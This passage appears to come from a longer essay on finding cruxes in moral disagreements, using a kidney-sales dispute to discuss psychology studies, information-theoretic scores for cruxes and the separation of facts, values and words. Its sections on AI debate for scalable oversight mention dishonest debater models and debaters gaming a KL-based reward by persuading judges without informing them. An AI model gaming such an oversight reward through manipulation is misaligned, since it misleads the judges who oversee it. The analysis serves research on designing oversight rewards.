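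The best controlled evidence involves language models. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, adapted double crux for pairs of models that had given different answers, one of them correct, to expert-level exam questions. On each turn, each model identified a crux in the previous exchange, updated its confidence, and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model then read the exchange and gave a final answer. It was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. Choosing between the two answers at random would have scored about 50%.

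This is a large improvement, but looking for cruxes may not have caused it. The models in the standard debates had to defend their first answers to the end. In the other condition they could change their minds, and if they agreed, the judge mostly had to accept what they agreed on. A fairer comparison would let models change their answers without asking them to look for cruxes. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and follow instructions, and say that a dishonest model would be a problem for either method.

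They also define a crux more loosely, as a disputed premise, step or sub-question drawn from the differences between two arguments, whether or not settling it would change either model's answer. Their questions all have correct answers, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the method would help with kidney sales.

### Whether people know what their moral views rest on

Double crux relies on people knowing what would change their minds. According to an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, this often fails because the objection someone raises is not their "true rejection", meaning they would still reject the view if the objection were fully answered. Psychologists have found mixed evidence on whether this is true of moral views in particular.

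In *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000) interviewed 30 students about stories designed to describe offensive but harmless acts. In the best known, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once on holiday, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. In another, a woman who works in a laboratory takes home and eats a piece of a donated corpse that is due to be destroyed. Only 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable, and 13% said the same of what the woman did.

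The interviewer then challenged the students' reasons. When students mentioned the risk of a child with birth defects, the interviewer reminded them about the contraception. Many students dropped one reason after another, kept their verdict, and said they couldn't explain it. If the risk to a child had been their crux, removing it should have changed their minds. Haidt and colleagues concluded that moral judgments often come from intuition, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

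Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) disagreed in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. They found that many people didn't believe such an act would be harmless, even after being told that Julie and Mark came to no harm, so they still had a reason to object. Others thought that incest is wrong in itself, which is also a reason, even if the interviewer wouldn't accept it as one. Once Royzman and colleagues set aside everyone with either kind of reason, only one of 53 participants was left who condemned the act without any reason.

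But people can agree with a reason without having based their judgment on it. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalizations*, checked whether people mentioned the reason themselves before seeing it on a list, and whether they applied it consistently in other situations. Few people met this stricter standard for harm-based reasons, and signs of dumbfounding returned. The stories are also unusual. Someone who can't explain a reaction to incest may understand their own opinion on organ sales much better, because they have heard people argue about that topic.

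Reasons also seem to have little effect on decisions that people have already made. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas. They then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and decided again. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was small, and most people in every group kept their first decision. Participants also rated the reasons for their own side as better.

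This result shows that giving someone a list of good opposing arguments is a poor way to find out what their view depends on. The participants' decisions may still have had cruxes. The researchers supplied the reasons without asking the participants what would change their minds, so the reasons may not have addressed those cruxes.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with 12 moral statements on a paper form. One statement was about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. As participants turned the pages, a hidden strip of paper came away, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. The participants then read some of their answers aloud and explained them. 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% at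 least once argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

Those people sincerely explained views they hadn't expressed, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a view rests on the reasons given. The experiment doesn't show that everyone's moral views are this flexible. Participants noticed many of the reversals, and some may not have had much of an opinion on a statement they had just read on a form, whereas Ana has presumably thought about kidney sales for longer.

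A commenter on Tyre's post points out another way a crux can mislead, even if the person is right about what would change their mind. Ana may oppose the market because she thinks payment won't increase supply. Or she may have opposed it from the start, and found the pessimistic forecasts more believable as a result. In either case, news that payment increases supply might shake her view. But in the second case she would still have her original reason, so she would probably be confused for a while and then go back to opposing the market.

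### Testing a crux by changing the case

A person's stated crux is best treated as a hypothesis about what would change their mind. It is a good place to start, since nobody else has better access to what they think, but it needs checking. No published study seems to have asked people for the cruxes of a moral view and then tested each one, although the experiments above suggest how to do it.

A debater can test a stated crux by changing it and leaving everything else the same. If Ana says that supply is her crux, the debater can describe a scheme that increases supply by a fifth and ask whether she would accept it. If she still objects, either supply isn't her crux or she doesn't believe the description. Julie and Mark's story shows why the debater has to ask which it is. If Ana suspects that the extra kidneys would disappear after a few years, her objection doesn't show what she would think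 if they didn't.

A debater can also change details that aren't supposed to matter. Suppose Ana says her only concern is whether sellers are desperate, and the debater describes two schemes whose sellers are equally well off. In one, a public agency allocates the kidneys by medical need, and in the other they go to the highest bidder. If she accepts the first and rejects the second, she has another concern that she didn't mention.

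A third check is to apply the same reason to a different subject, as McHugh and colleagues did. If Ana thinks that poverty makes consent to selling a kidney invalid, the debater can ask about poor people who take dangerous jobs on fishing boats. She may object to that too, which supports her account. Or she may accept those jobs and say that a worker can quit, while a kidney can't be put back. Her reply could be a more accurate statement of her crux rather than an excuse, and the debater can test it with a case in which the harm to the seller is reversible.

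The order of the questions matters because people tend to stand by their decisions. If Ana has just announced that supply is her crux, she may accept the version of the scheme with more kidneys just to be consistent. Researchers could avoid this by asking about the changed cases first, mixing them with unrelated ones, or returning to them days later. They could also show different versions to different people, but that would show what matters to people on average, not to Ana.

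Even a crux that passes all of these checks predicts only what Ana would say about descriptions. The gains in transplants in Elias and colleagues' survey were also hypothetical, and nobody knows how many of the people who would switch to favouring payment for a hypothetical gain would also switch if a real scheme produced it.

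## How can the informativeness of a crux be measured?

If cruxes are a matter of degree, rewarding AI debaters for finding good ones requires a way to score them. Forecasting researchers use two measures. The value of information (VOI) of a crux is how much one person expects to learn about the main question from the crux's answer. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much that answer should narrow the disagreement between two people, on average. Researchers designed both measures for questions about future events, whose answers eventually become known.

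The example below uses made-up numbers, which replace the earlier ones for Ana and Ben. Debaters have proposed two cruxes for the dispute over kidney sales: that sellers end up worse off, and that payment lowers the total supply of kidneys. Ana and Ben each say how likely they think each claim is, and what their credence in legal sales would be if they learned that it was true or false.

| | Ana | Ben |
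|---|---|---|
| Credence that sales should be legal | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Credence that sellers end up worse off | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Credence in legal sales if they do | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Credence in legal sales if they don't | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Credence that payment lowers supply | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Credence in legal sales if it does | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Credence in legal sales if it doesn't | 0.75 | 0.85 |

### How much one person expects to learn

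VOI is based on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If someone's credence in a claim is p, their entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when the person is certain either way and highest, at 1 bit, when their credence is 0.5. Ana's credence of 0.30 gives an entropy of 0.881 bits.

*CruxBench* defines VOI as the amount by which learning the answer to a crux reduces entropy on average:

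VOI = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀).

Here p is the person's current credence in the main claim, and q is their credence that the crux is true. Their credence in the main claim conditional on the crux being true is p₁, and conditional on it being false is p₀.

If Ana learns that sellers end up worse off, her credence in legal sales falls to 0.10 and her entropy to 0.469 bits. If she learns that they don't, her credence rises to 0.50 and her entropy to 1 bit. She thinks the two answers are equally likely, so she expects an entropy of 0.734 bits afterwards. The VOI is her current entropy of 0.881 bits minus 0.734 bits, or about 0.147 bits.

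She can expect to learn only about 0.070 bits from the supply crux. She is already 90% sure that payment lowers supply, and confirmation would move her only from 0.30 to 0.25. She would learn a lot if she turned out to be wrong, but she gives that only a 10% chance.

These figures are hard to interpret by themselves, partly because someone who is nearly certain has little entropy to lose. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides VOI by H(p), the amount the person would learn from the answer to the main question, which is the most they could learn. The seller crux gives Ana about 17% of her maximum, and the supply crux about 8%.

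VOI also has a second interpretation, as the mutual information between the crux and the main claim. Mutual information measures how far two things are from being unrelated. Ana's numbers imply these probabilities for the four possible combinations:

| | Sales should be legal | Sales should not be legal |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers end up worse off | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Sellers don't end up worse off | 0.25 | 0.25 |

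If she thought the two claims were unrelated, each row of the table would contain 0.15 and 0.35. To get the mutual information, one divides each probability in the actual table by the corresponding value for unrelated claims, takes the logarithm, multiplies it by the actual probability, and adds the four results. The sum is −0.079 + 0.163 + 0.184 − 0.121, which is again 0.147 bits.

The two calculations always agree. If m is the answer to the main question and c is the answer to the crux, mutual information is the average of log₂ [P(m, c) / (P(m) P(c))]. Because P(m, c) equals P(c) P(m | c), this logarithm simplifies to log₂ P(m | c) − log₂ P(m). The average of −log₂ P(m) is the entropy at the start, and the average of log₂ P(m | c) is minus the entropy that remains once the crux is settled, so their sum is the VOI.

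These calculations assume that a person's credences are consistent. Ana's present credence should equal the average of her two conditional credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is: p = q p₁ + (1 − q) p₀. Hers does, since half of 0.10 plus half of 0.50 is 0.30. People who answer such questions quickly can easily give slightly inconsistent numbers, and small errors matter. If Ana had said 0.20 instead of 0.10, her weighted average would be 0.35, five points above her present credence. The entropy formula would then give a VOI of 0.020 bits, while another formula, described below, that should give the same result would give 0.081. Researchers should check the numbers and let people revise them before calculating anything.

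### Scoring a single change of mind

A forecaster can state both conditional credences in advance, but a market shows only how traders responded to the answer they got, not how the price would have moved after the other one. *CruxBench* therefore has only the price before the crux was settled, p, and the price afterwards, p′.

There are two ways to score that single change. One is the fall in entropy, H(p) − H(p′). The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new belief from the old one, which measures how different two probability distributions are:

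KL(p′ ‖ p) = p′ log₂ (p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂ ((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

For the seller crux, Ana's two possible changes score as follows:

| What Ana learns | Her credence | Fall in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers end up worse off | 0.30 to 0.10 | 0.412 | 0.168 |
| They don't | 0.30 to 0.50 | −0.119 | 0.126 |
| Average | | 0.147 | 0.147 |

The averages match each other and the VOI, even though the scores for each answer are quite different. An identity in *CruxBench* explains why:

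fall in entropy = KL divergence + (p′ − p) log₂ (p/(1 − p)).

The last term depends on the direction of the change. If the average of the new credence p′, weighted as above, is p, this term averages to zero. Either score is then an unbiased estimate of VOI, so averaging it over many cruxes gives the right answer. McCaslin and colleagues describe the KL divergence after one answer as equal to the fall in entropy, but by this identity the two are generally equal only on average.

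The difference between KL divergence and the fall in entropy matters when someone becomes less certain. In an example from *CruxBench*, a person is 90% confident that a candidate will win an election, then drops to 50% after hearing about a scandal. The person has clearly learned something, and the KL divergence is 0.737 bits, but the fall in entropy is −0.531 bits, as though they had lost information. The benchmark uses KL divergence because it is never negative and varies less from one observation to the next when changes are small.

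KL divergence seems better for moral debates too. A debate that makes an overconfident judge less certain may have helped them, but a score based on the fall in entropy would penalise it. However, KL divergence rewards any change in belief, including one caused by skilful persuasion. Suppose a debater can reliably move judges' credence from 0.30 to 0.50 whatever the facts are. Each change scores 0.126 bits, although the judges have learned nothing.

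The requirement that beliefs average out rules this out in theory, because judges who knew they were going to be pushed upwards would already have moved, but it needs checking in practice. Across 2,088 settled cruxes in the benchmark, the average market price afterwards was within one percentage point of the average price before at every level. An experimenter could similarly test whether debates on a question move judges predictably in one direction. A predictable shift would suggest that something other than information was moving them, though it wouldn't show what.

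### Other ways to score a question

A simpler measure, which psychologists call impact, is how far a person's credence moves, ignoring direction. The seller crux would move Ana's credence by 0.20 whatever the answer. The supply crux would move it by 0.05 with probability 0.9 and by 0.45 with probability 0.1, or 0.09 on average.

*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows what is wrong with this. The paper calls a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news to someone facing some particular decision, and proves that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions. News that changes no beliefs must score zero, news must never score below zero, and the expected total score for two pieces of news must not depend on the order in which they arrive.

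Absolute change fails the third condition. Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and will receive both conclusive proof and a weak clue that, on its own, would move them to 0.4 or 0.6. If the proof comes first, they move by 0.5 and the clue adds nothing. If the clue comes first, they move by 0.1 and then by 0.48 on average, for a total of 0.58. The judge ends up knowing the same thing either way, but a debater rewarded for absolute change would earn more by holding back the proof until after the clue. Squaring each change before adding them up fixes this, since both orders then give an average total of 0.25. KL divergence is also valid. Frankel and Kamenica also prove that valid measures are the only reward schemes that never create an incentive to delay revealing information.

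Many measures are valid, and they can rank cruxes differently. Suppose Ana has to vote on a bill to legalise sales, and would vote for it only if her credence that sales should be legal were above 0.5. Settling the seller crux could raise her credence to 0.50 at most, so it wouldn't change her vote and is worth 0 for that decision. Settling the supply crux has a 10% chance of raising her credence to 0.75 and changing her vote. If voting for the bill is worth 0.5 when sales should be legal and −0.5 when they shouldn't, and voting against it is worth 0, then settling the supply crux is worth 0.025. The supply crux is therefore the only one of the two that matters for her vote, even though it has half the VOI of the seller crux. The threshold definition of a crux, which gave odd results as a general measure, is reasonable for someone making a yes-or-no decision.

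A measure called Bayesian diagnosticity has a more serious flaw. It scores a question by the average likelihood ratio of its possible answers. An answer's likelihood ratio compares its probability if the main claim is true with its probability if the claim is false, dividing the larger by the smaller. *Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) gives an example from an imaginary planet where 70% of creatures are gloms and the rest are fizos. Almost all fizos wear a hula hoop and almost no gloms do, so asking about the hoop identifies 99.99% of creatures correctly. One glom in 10,000 drinks iced tea, and no fizo does. Asking about tea is nearly useless, because the answer will almost always be no. But a yes would prove that the creature is a glom, so its likelihood ratio is infinite, which makes the tea question's score infinite too.

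People don't seem to judge questions by diagnosticity. Nelson asked 151 students to rank questions of this kind by usefulness. Of these students, 32% ranked them exactly as VOI does, another 27% ranked them as absolute change does, and none ranked them as diagnosticity does. A reward based on diagnosticity would favour debaters who point to extremely unlikely discoveries that would settle the kidney question, such as proof that every donor dies within a year. VOI avoids this because even conclusive proof provides only a limited number of bits, so a tiny chance of getting it adds very little.

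### Whether the answer would bring two people closer

The measures so far each concern one person. Ana and Ben may also want to know which crux would bring their views closer together.

Their credences are now 0.50 apart. If they learn that sellers end up worse off, Ana moves to 0.10 and Ben to 0.70, and the gap grows to 0.60. If they learn the opposite, the gap shrinks to 0.40. They think both answers are equally likely, so the expected gap is still 0.50. The supply crux would leave them only 0.10 apart whatever the answer.

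This is because Ana and Ben are both uncertain whether sellers end up worse off, but already agree about how likely it is. They disagree sharply about whether payment lowers supply, and would nearly agree about legal sales if they knew the answer. If Ben adopted Ana's credence of 0.9 that payment lowers supply, his credence in legal sales would fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, developed VOD to find cruxes of this second type. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which had brought together people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. They measure the disagreement between two credences, a and b, by asking how much each person would gain in accuracy by adopting the other's credence if the other were right, and adding the two gains:

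D(a, b) = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a).

VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they expect once the crux is settled:

VOD = D(pᴬ, pᴮ) − w D(p₁ᴬ, p₁ᴮ) − (1 − w) D(p₀ᴬ, p₀ᴮ).

The superscripts stand for the two people, and w is the probability that the crux is true. Settling a crux with a positive VOD should reduce the disagreement, and settling one with a negative VOD should increase it. Rosenberg and colleagues call these convergent and divergent cruxes.

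The people may also disagree about how likely the crux is, so a choice has to be made about whose probability to use for w. Rosenberg and colleagues compromise by converting both credences to odds, multiplying these together and taking the square root. Ana's 0.9 that payment lowers supply is odds of 9 to 1, and Ben's 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9, so the compromise is 1 to 1 and w is 0.5. One advantage of this method is that the probabilities of the crux and its opposite still add up to 1.

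The choice of probability for the crux can decide whether it counts as convergent. In one example, Alice thinks there is a 99% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will arrive, and Bob thinks there is a 1% chance. Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 60% with or without AGI. Bob puts it at 60% with AGI and 0.4% without, or about 1% overall. If AGI arrives, they will agree completely. If it doesn't, they will disagree slightly more than they do now. With the compromise probability of 0.5, VOD is about 0.52, and the crux is convergent. Using Alice's 99% would raise VOD to about 1.27, but using Bob's 1% would lower it to about −0.2, making the crux divergent. So a positive VOD doesn't mean that both people expect to converge.

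These figures are consistent with base-10 logarithms. Using the same base, the VOD for Ana and Ben is about −0.10 for the seller crux and about 0.46 for the supply crux. McCaslin and colleagues also express VOD as a share of the initial disagreement, and that share is 95% for the supply crux.

The seller crux gets a negative score even though the expected gap stays at 0.50, because D grows faster than the gap. D equals the gap between the two credences multiplied by the difference between their log odds, so widening the gap from 0.50 to 0.60 adds more to D than narrowing it to 0.40 takes away. Someone who cares only about the distance between the credences could use that distance instead, and by that measure the seller crux makes no difference.

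A crux can therefore inform a judge without narrowing a dispute, and the crux that narrows it may not be the one that informs the judge most. VOI favours the seller crux if Ana alone is judging, while VOD strongly favours the supply crux if the aim is to find out why she and Ben disagree. Designers of a clarification reward have to specify whether it is for informing the judge or narrowing the dispute, because a debater trained on one might neglect the other.

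Ana's low VOI for the supply crux also depends on her own estimate of the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate a variant that combines how much one side would change its mind with the other side's probabilities. Ben thinks there is a 90% chance that Ana is wrong about supply, so using his probabilities, she should expect to learn 0.559 bits, eight times as much as she herself expects. A difference this large suggests that the two could make a bet, and that a reward based only on the judge's own VOI would undervalue the claims that the judge is most confidently wrong about.

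### What a credence in a moral claim means

These formulas treat Ana's 0.30 as a probability. A forecaster's 0.30 is easy to understand, because the event will either happen or not. It is less clear what it means to be 30% confident that kidney sales should be legal, and philosophers would explain it differently depending on what they think moral claims are.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. On this view, Ana's credence is her degree of confidence that the claim is true, like a mathematician's confidence in an unproved conjecture. The formulas then apply unchanged. An evaluative claim such as "poverty makes consent invalid" can also be a crux, with its own q, p₁ and p₀.

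Measuring these credences would still be difficult. Rosenberg and colleagues explain VOI as the expected improvement in a person's log score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Researchers can't calculate Ana's log score, because they can't look up whether kidney sales should be legal. So they can't pay her for accuracy, a common way to encourage careful answers, or check whether the moral claims to which she gives a credence of 0.30 are true about 30% of the time. They can only check whether her credences are consistent with each other. And since no observation will settle whether poverty makes consent invalid, her conditional credences for that crux are guesses about what she would think if an argument convinced her.

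Ana's 0.30 could also come from different kinds of uncertainty. She might be sure that sales are acceptable if sellers do well, but unsure how sellers do. Or she might know how sellers do, but be unsure whether their welfare matters more than the lives saved. Entropy is 0.881 bits in both cases, but a study of sellers could reduce her uncertainty only in the first.

Expressivists think that someone who calls kidney sales wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. This makes it hard to say what Ana is 30% confident of. The number can't just be the strength of her attitude, because a person can be certain that breaking a trivial promise is wrong but disapprove only mildly, or be very unsure whether abortion is wrong but think it is a grave wrong if it is wrong at all. The number also can't be how fixed her attitude is, since people can hold a view tentatively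 for decades. An expressivist has to find something else in a person's attitudes that behaves like confidence.

Some expressivists argue that their theory can make sense of ordinary talk about moral truth and moral belief. If they are right, it may also make sense of moral credence, and Ana could use the formulas as a realist would. She could instead treat her 30% credence as a prediction about herself, the chance that she would support legal sales if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through. That is an ordinary claim about her psychology, so VOI applies to it unchanged.

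VOD becomes harder to interpret, though. Ana is predicting her own considered attitude and Ben is predicting his, so 0.30 and 0.80 could both be good forecasts. It no longer makes sense to ask how much accuracy Ana would gain by adopting Ben's credence if he were right, because his forecast isn't about her. The calculation gives the same number, but a fall in D now means their attitudes are likely to become more alike. That might make it easier for them to agree on a law, but it wouldn't mean either had corrected a mistake.

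### What to ask someone who rejects moral credences

Some people will refuse to put a probability on a moral claim, perhaps for good reasons. Researchers can still find out how much a crux matters to them by asking them to make decisions.

Suppose Ana reads descriptions of 20 payment schemes and says whether she would allow each one. She allows one of the ten that leave sellers worse off and five of the ten that don't, which is 10% and 50%, or 30% overall. Putting these proportions into the VOI formula gives 0.147 bits, the same as before, although nobody has asked her for a credence. The result is the mutual information between whether a scheme harms sellers and whether Ana allows it. It measures how strongly her decisions depend on harm to sellers, whatever she or anyone else believes about the nature of morality.

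This is a numerical version of testing a crux by changing the case, and it has the same limitations. It also needs many decisions from each person. With only 20 decisions, a feature that had no effect on Ana's choices would still score roughly 0.04 bits on average by chance. The researcher also chooses what share of the schemes harm sellers, so the result doesn't reflect how likely Ana thinks such harm is in real life. Researchers could ask her that separately, since it is an empirical question and assigning a probability to the answer raises none of these philosophical problems.

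Researchers could also ask for a switching point, such as the smallest increase in transplants that would lead her to accept payment, and compare hers with Ben's. Or they could ask both to rate their support from −10 to 10 before and after a debate. A rating is easy to give, but it probably mixes confidence with strength of feeling, so it doesn't make sense to treat it as a probability in the entropy formula. Two people who both choose 6 may also mean different things by it.

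Ana could also forecast how likely she is to support legal sales a month from now, after reading an independent report on how sellers have fared. Researchers can check this forecast and pay her for accuracy, but she can make it come true by deciding in advance what to say.

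## Can a moral disagreement be divided into facts, values and words?

If Ana and Ben settled whether payment lowers the supply of kidneys, they would still be 0.10 apart, whatever the answer. That remaining gap could come from their values, from other facts, or from a word they use differently. A debater who told them that 0.40 of their disagreement is about facts and 0.10 is about values might therefore be wrong. Some philosophers also doubt that anyone can separate facts, values and words cleanly.

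### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the classic account of this division in the 1930s and 1940s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, two people disagree in belief when their beliefs can't all be true and at least one of them wants to bring the beliefs into line. They disagree in attitude when they want things that can't both happen. For example, two friends who want to have dinner together may agree about what every restaurant in town is like, but one wants music and the other wants quiet. Similarly, John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous, and John agrees that it is but wants to play anyway.

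Stevenson thought that moral arguments almost always involve disagreement in both attitude and belief. When a union asks for higher wages and the company refuses, they disagree in attitude. They may also disagree in belief, about how much the cost of living has risen or how much the company could pay and still make a profit.

He thought attitudes played the main role in these arguments. According to a summary of his work by Oxford University Press, they determine which disputed facts are relevant and whether the argument is over. The cost of living matters in the wage dispute because the union cares how workers live. Supply matters to Ben because he wants more transplants. If neither he nor Ana cared about the number of transplants, a debater could settle the supply figures without bringing them any closer to agreement.

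Stevenson was a forerunner of the expressivists, but moral realists can use his distinction too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that realists and their opponents can agree on typical examples of moral disagreement, and that these often stem from conflicting beliefs about non-moral facts. A debater can therefore look for the facts Ana and Ben disagree about without first deciding what moral claims are.

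### Whether a moral disagreement can survive agreement on the facts

Some disagreements that look moral may disappear once people agree on the facts. People often disagree about the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects. A society that accepts polygamy and one that rejects it may share basic principles but apply them to different conditions.

Other disagreements may be fundamental: they would persist even if both sides knew all the relevant non-moral facts and reasoned well. In a survey on kidney payments by Elias and colleagues, many respondents kept their view however many extra transplants payment would bring. This doesn't show that their disagreement was fundamental, because they could still have disagreed about other facts, such as how sellers would fare.

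The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for fundamental disagreement by studying the Hopi, a Native American people. In 1954 he reported that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he didn't think different non-moral beliefs could explain. Michele Moody-Adams criticised his study in a 1997 book. A conclusion like Brandt's is hard to establish because it requires ruling out every factual belief that might explain the difference, and people may never mention some of those beliefs because they seem too obvious.

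John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich proposed a more recent candidate. They drew on research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied why certain types of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attributed the difference to a Southern "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South were descended from herders, for whom a reputation for violent revenge made cattle theft less likely. Doris and his colleagues argued that Northerners and Southerners would probably still disagree about such violence even if they agreed on the facts.

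They accept that this is tentative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one or both groups might change their views if they reflected on them more systematically. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a failure of reasoning. Many think emotions distort moral judgment, for example, while others think emotions sometimes help people see what matters. Until they settle such questions, nobody can say with confidence how much moral disagreement is fundamental.

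Designers of a clarification reward don't have to wait for that. They need to know whether two particular people would still disagree if they agreed on certain facts, and they can ask those people. But first the debaters have to make sure the two people are talking about the same thing.

### Taking away the contested word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers discusses an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the tree between them. The dispute is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being first to the north of it, then to the east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

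Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He proposes a test for this:

1. Ban the word, along with its close synonyms.
2. Look for a claim, stated without the word, that the two people still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If they find one, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and they can argue about that claim instead. If they can't, it probably was.

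As a rough guide, he counts the new claim as part of the original dispute if reasonable people who agreed on whether it is true would then agree on the original question. This is very close to a double crux, so a debater who tries to restate a dispute without its contested word is also looking for a crux.

In Ana and Ben's dispute over "exploitation", the debater bans the word and replaces it with two terms, a device Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. Exploitation₁, Ana's sense, is a sale a person makes only because they are poor. Exploitation₂, Ben's sense, is a sale that leaves the seller worse off.

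The debater then asks how many sales would be of each type. If Ana and Ben give different answers, they have a factual dispute. The debater also asks whether the law should forbid exploitation₁ when the seller ends up better off. If Ana says yes and Ben says no, they have an evaluative dispute, which they can now discuss without the word. If they agree on both questions, and on everything else about the sales, they were only arguing about a word.

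The debater may also need to ban "worse off", because Ben might be thinking of money and Ana of health. It can instead ask about sellers' income and kidney function five years after the operation.

How a disagreement divides depends on who is arguing. Chalmers stresses that two people can have a verbal dispute over a sentence while another two have a substantive dispute over the same sentence. A debater therefore can't learn that disputes over "exploitation" are verbal and tell every judge the same thing. Agreement can also be merely verbal. Ana and Ben might both say that sellers must consent freely, but mean different things by "freely".

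The test can give the wrong answer if it removes too much moral vocabulary. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral word is "good". Speakers who banned it might be unable to state their disagreement, but the disagreement could still be real. English has many moral words, but a debater who bans "wrong", "unjust" and "should" at once could make almost any moral dispute seem to vanish.

Sometimes the choice of word has consequences. If a law prohibits exploitation, which sales are crimes depends on what the word means. Similarly, Chalmers says that people's attitude to an act may depend on whether their community calls it "torture". Plunkett and Sundell, in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, challenge the common argument that people who genuinely disagree must mean the same thing by their words. Two people can use a word differently and still disagree about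 how everyone ought to use it. Ana may want people to call poverty-driven sales "exploitation" because the word expresses disapproval, while Ben can understand her definition and still have a good reason to resist it.

### Fixing the facts and asking again

Once the words are clear, a debater can use what might be called the stipulation test. The debater chooses a factual claim, asks both people to suppose it has been settled, and asks for their verdicts again. Any disagreement that remains isn't due to their different beliefs about that claim.

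In the earlier example, Ana and Ben agree about how likely sellers are to end up worse off. If they both assumed that sellers do, or both assumed that sellers don't, the gap between them would still be 0.50 on average. Their beliefs about sellers therefore explain none of the gap, even though both verdicts depend on how sellers fare.

They disagree about supply. If both assumed the same answer, whichever it was, the gap would shrink to 0.10, so this disagreement explains 0.40 of it.

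The remaining 0.10 may still reflect factual disagreements between Ana and Ben, such as whether sellers would understand the risks or whether rich patients would get most of the kidneys. The debater can add these facts to the stipulation one at a time. If the gap remains after many additions, a difference in values becomes more plausible, but nobody can list every fact that might matter. Brandt's conclusion has the same problem on a larger scale.

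The 0.40 may not reflect only the effect on supply, either. If Ana learned that payment had raised supply, she might infer that many desperate people had come forward to sell, and her conditional credence would reflect that inference too. The debater could ask her to suppose that supply rises and nothing else she believes about the scheme changes. This isolates the claim better, but the imagined situation can make no sense, such as many more kidneys with no more sellers. People may also refuse to believe what they are asked to suppose, as in the studies of moral dumbfounding.

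### When the split depends on the starting point

The supply crux gives a neat answer only because it matters equally to both people. Suppose they consider a different claim, that most sellers would be in serious debt, and give these new made-up numbers:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that most sellers would be in serious debt | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Credence in legal sales if they would | 0.20 | 0.60 |
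| Credence in legal sales if they wouldn't | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overall credence in legal sales | 0.26 | 0.78 |

Their overall credences are 0.52 apart. The debater can estimate how much of this gap comes from their beliefs about debt by replacing one person's belief with the other's and recalculating. If Ana adopted Ben's credence of 0.1, her credence in legal sales would be 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. The gap would shrink to 0.04, so the factual difference would account for 0.48 of the 0.52. If Ben instead adopted Ana's credence of 0.9, his credence in legal sales would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62. The gap would shrink to 0.36, so the factual difference would account for 0.16.

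The same disagreement is therefore 92% factual by one calculation and 31% factual by the other, because debt matters more to Ana than to Ben. Her verdict changes by 0.60 depending on whether most sellers are in debt, while his changes by only 0.20. Their beliefs about debt differ by 0.80, so the factual part of the disagreement is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 using Ana's figure and 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 using Ben's. On the supply crux, each verdict changes by 0.50, so both calculations give 0.40.

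One solution is to average the two answers, which attributes 0.32 to the factual difference and leaves 0.20. Each answer comes from a different order of turning Ben's view into Ana's, changing either his belief about debt first or his views about what follows from it first. With more than two components, one averages over every possible order. Game theorists use this method, called the Shapley value, to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it.

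The average treats Ana and Ben alike, but it is still arbitrary. If Ben adopted only Ana's belief about debt, he would move 0.16 towards her. If he adopted only her views about what follows from it, he would move 0.04. If he adopted both, he would move 0.52, so 0.32 comes from the combination. Averaging assigns half of that 0.32 to each component, but nothing about Ana or Ben justifies an equal split.

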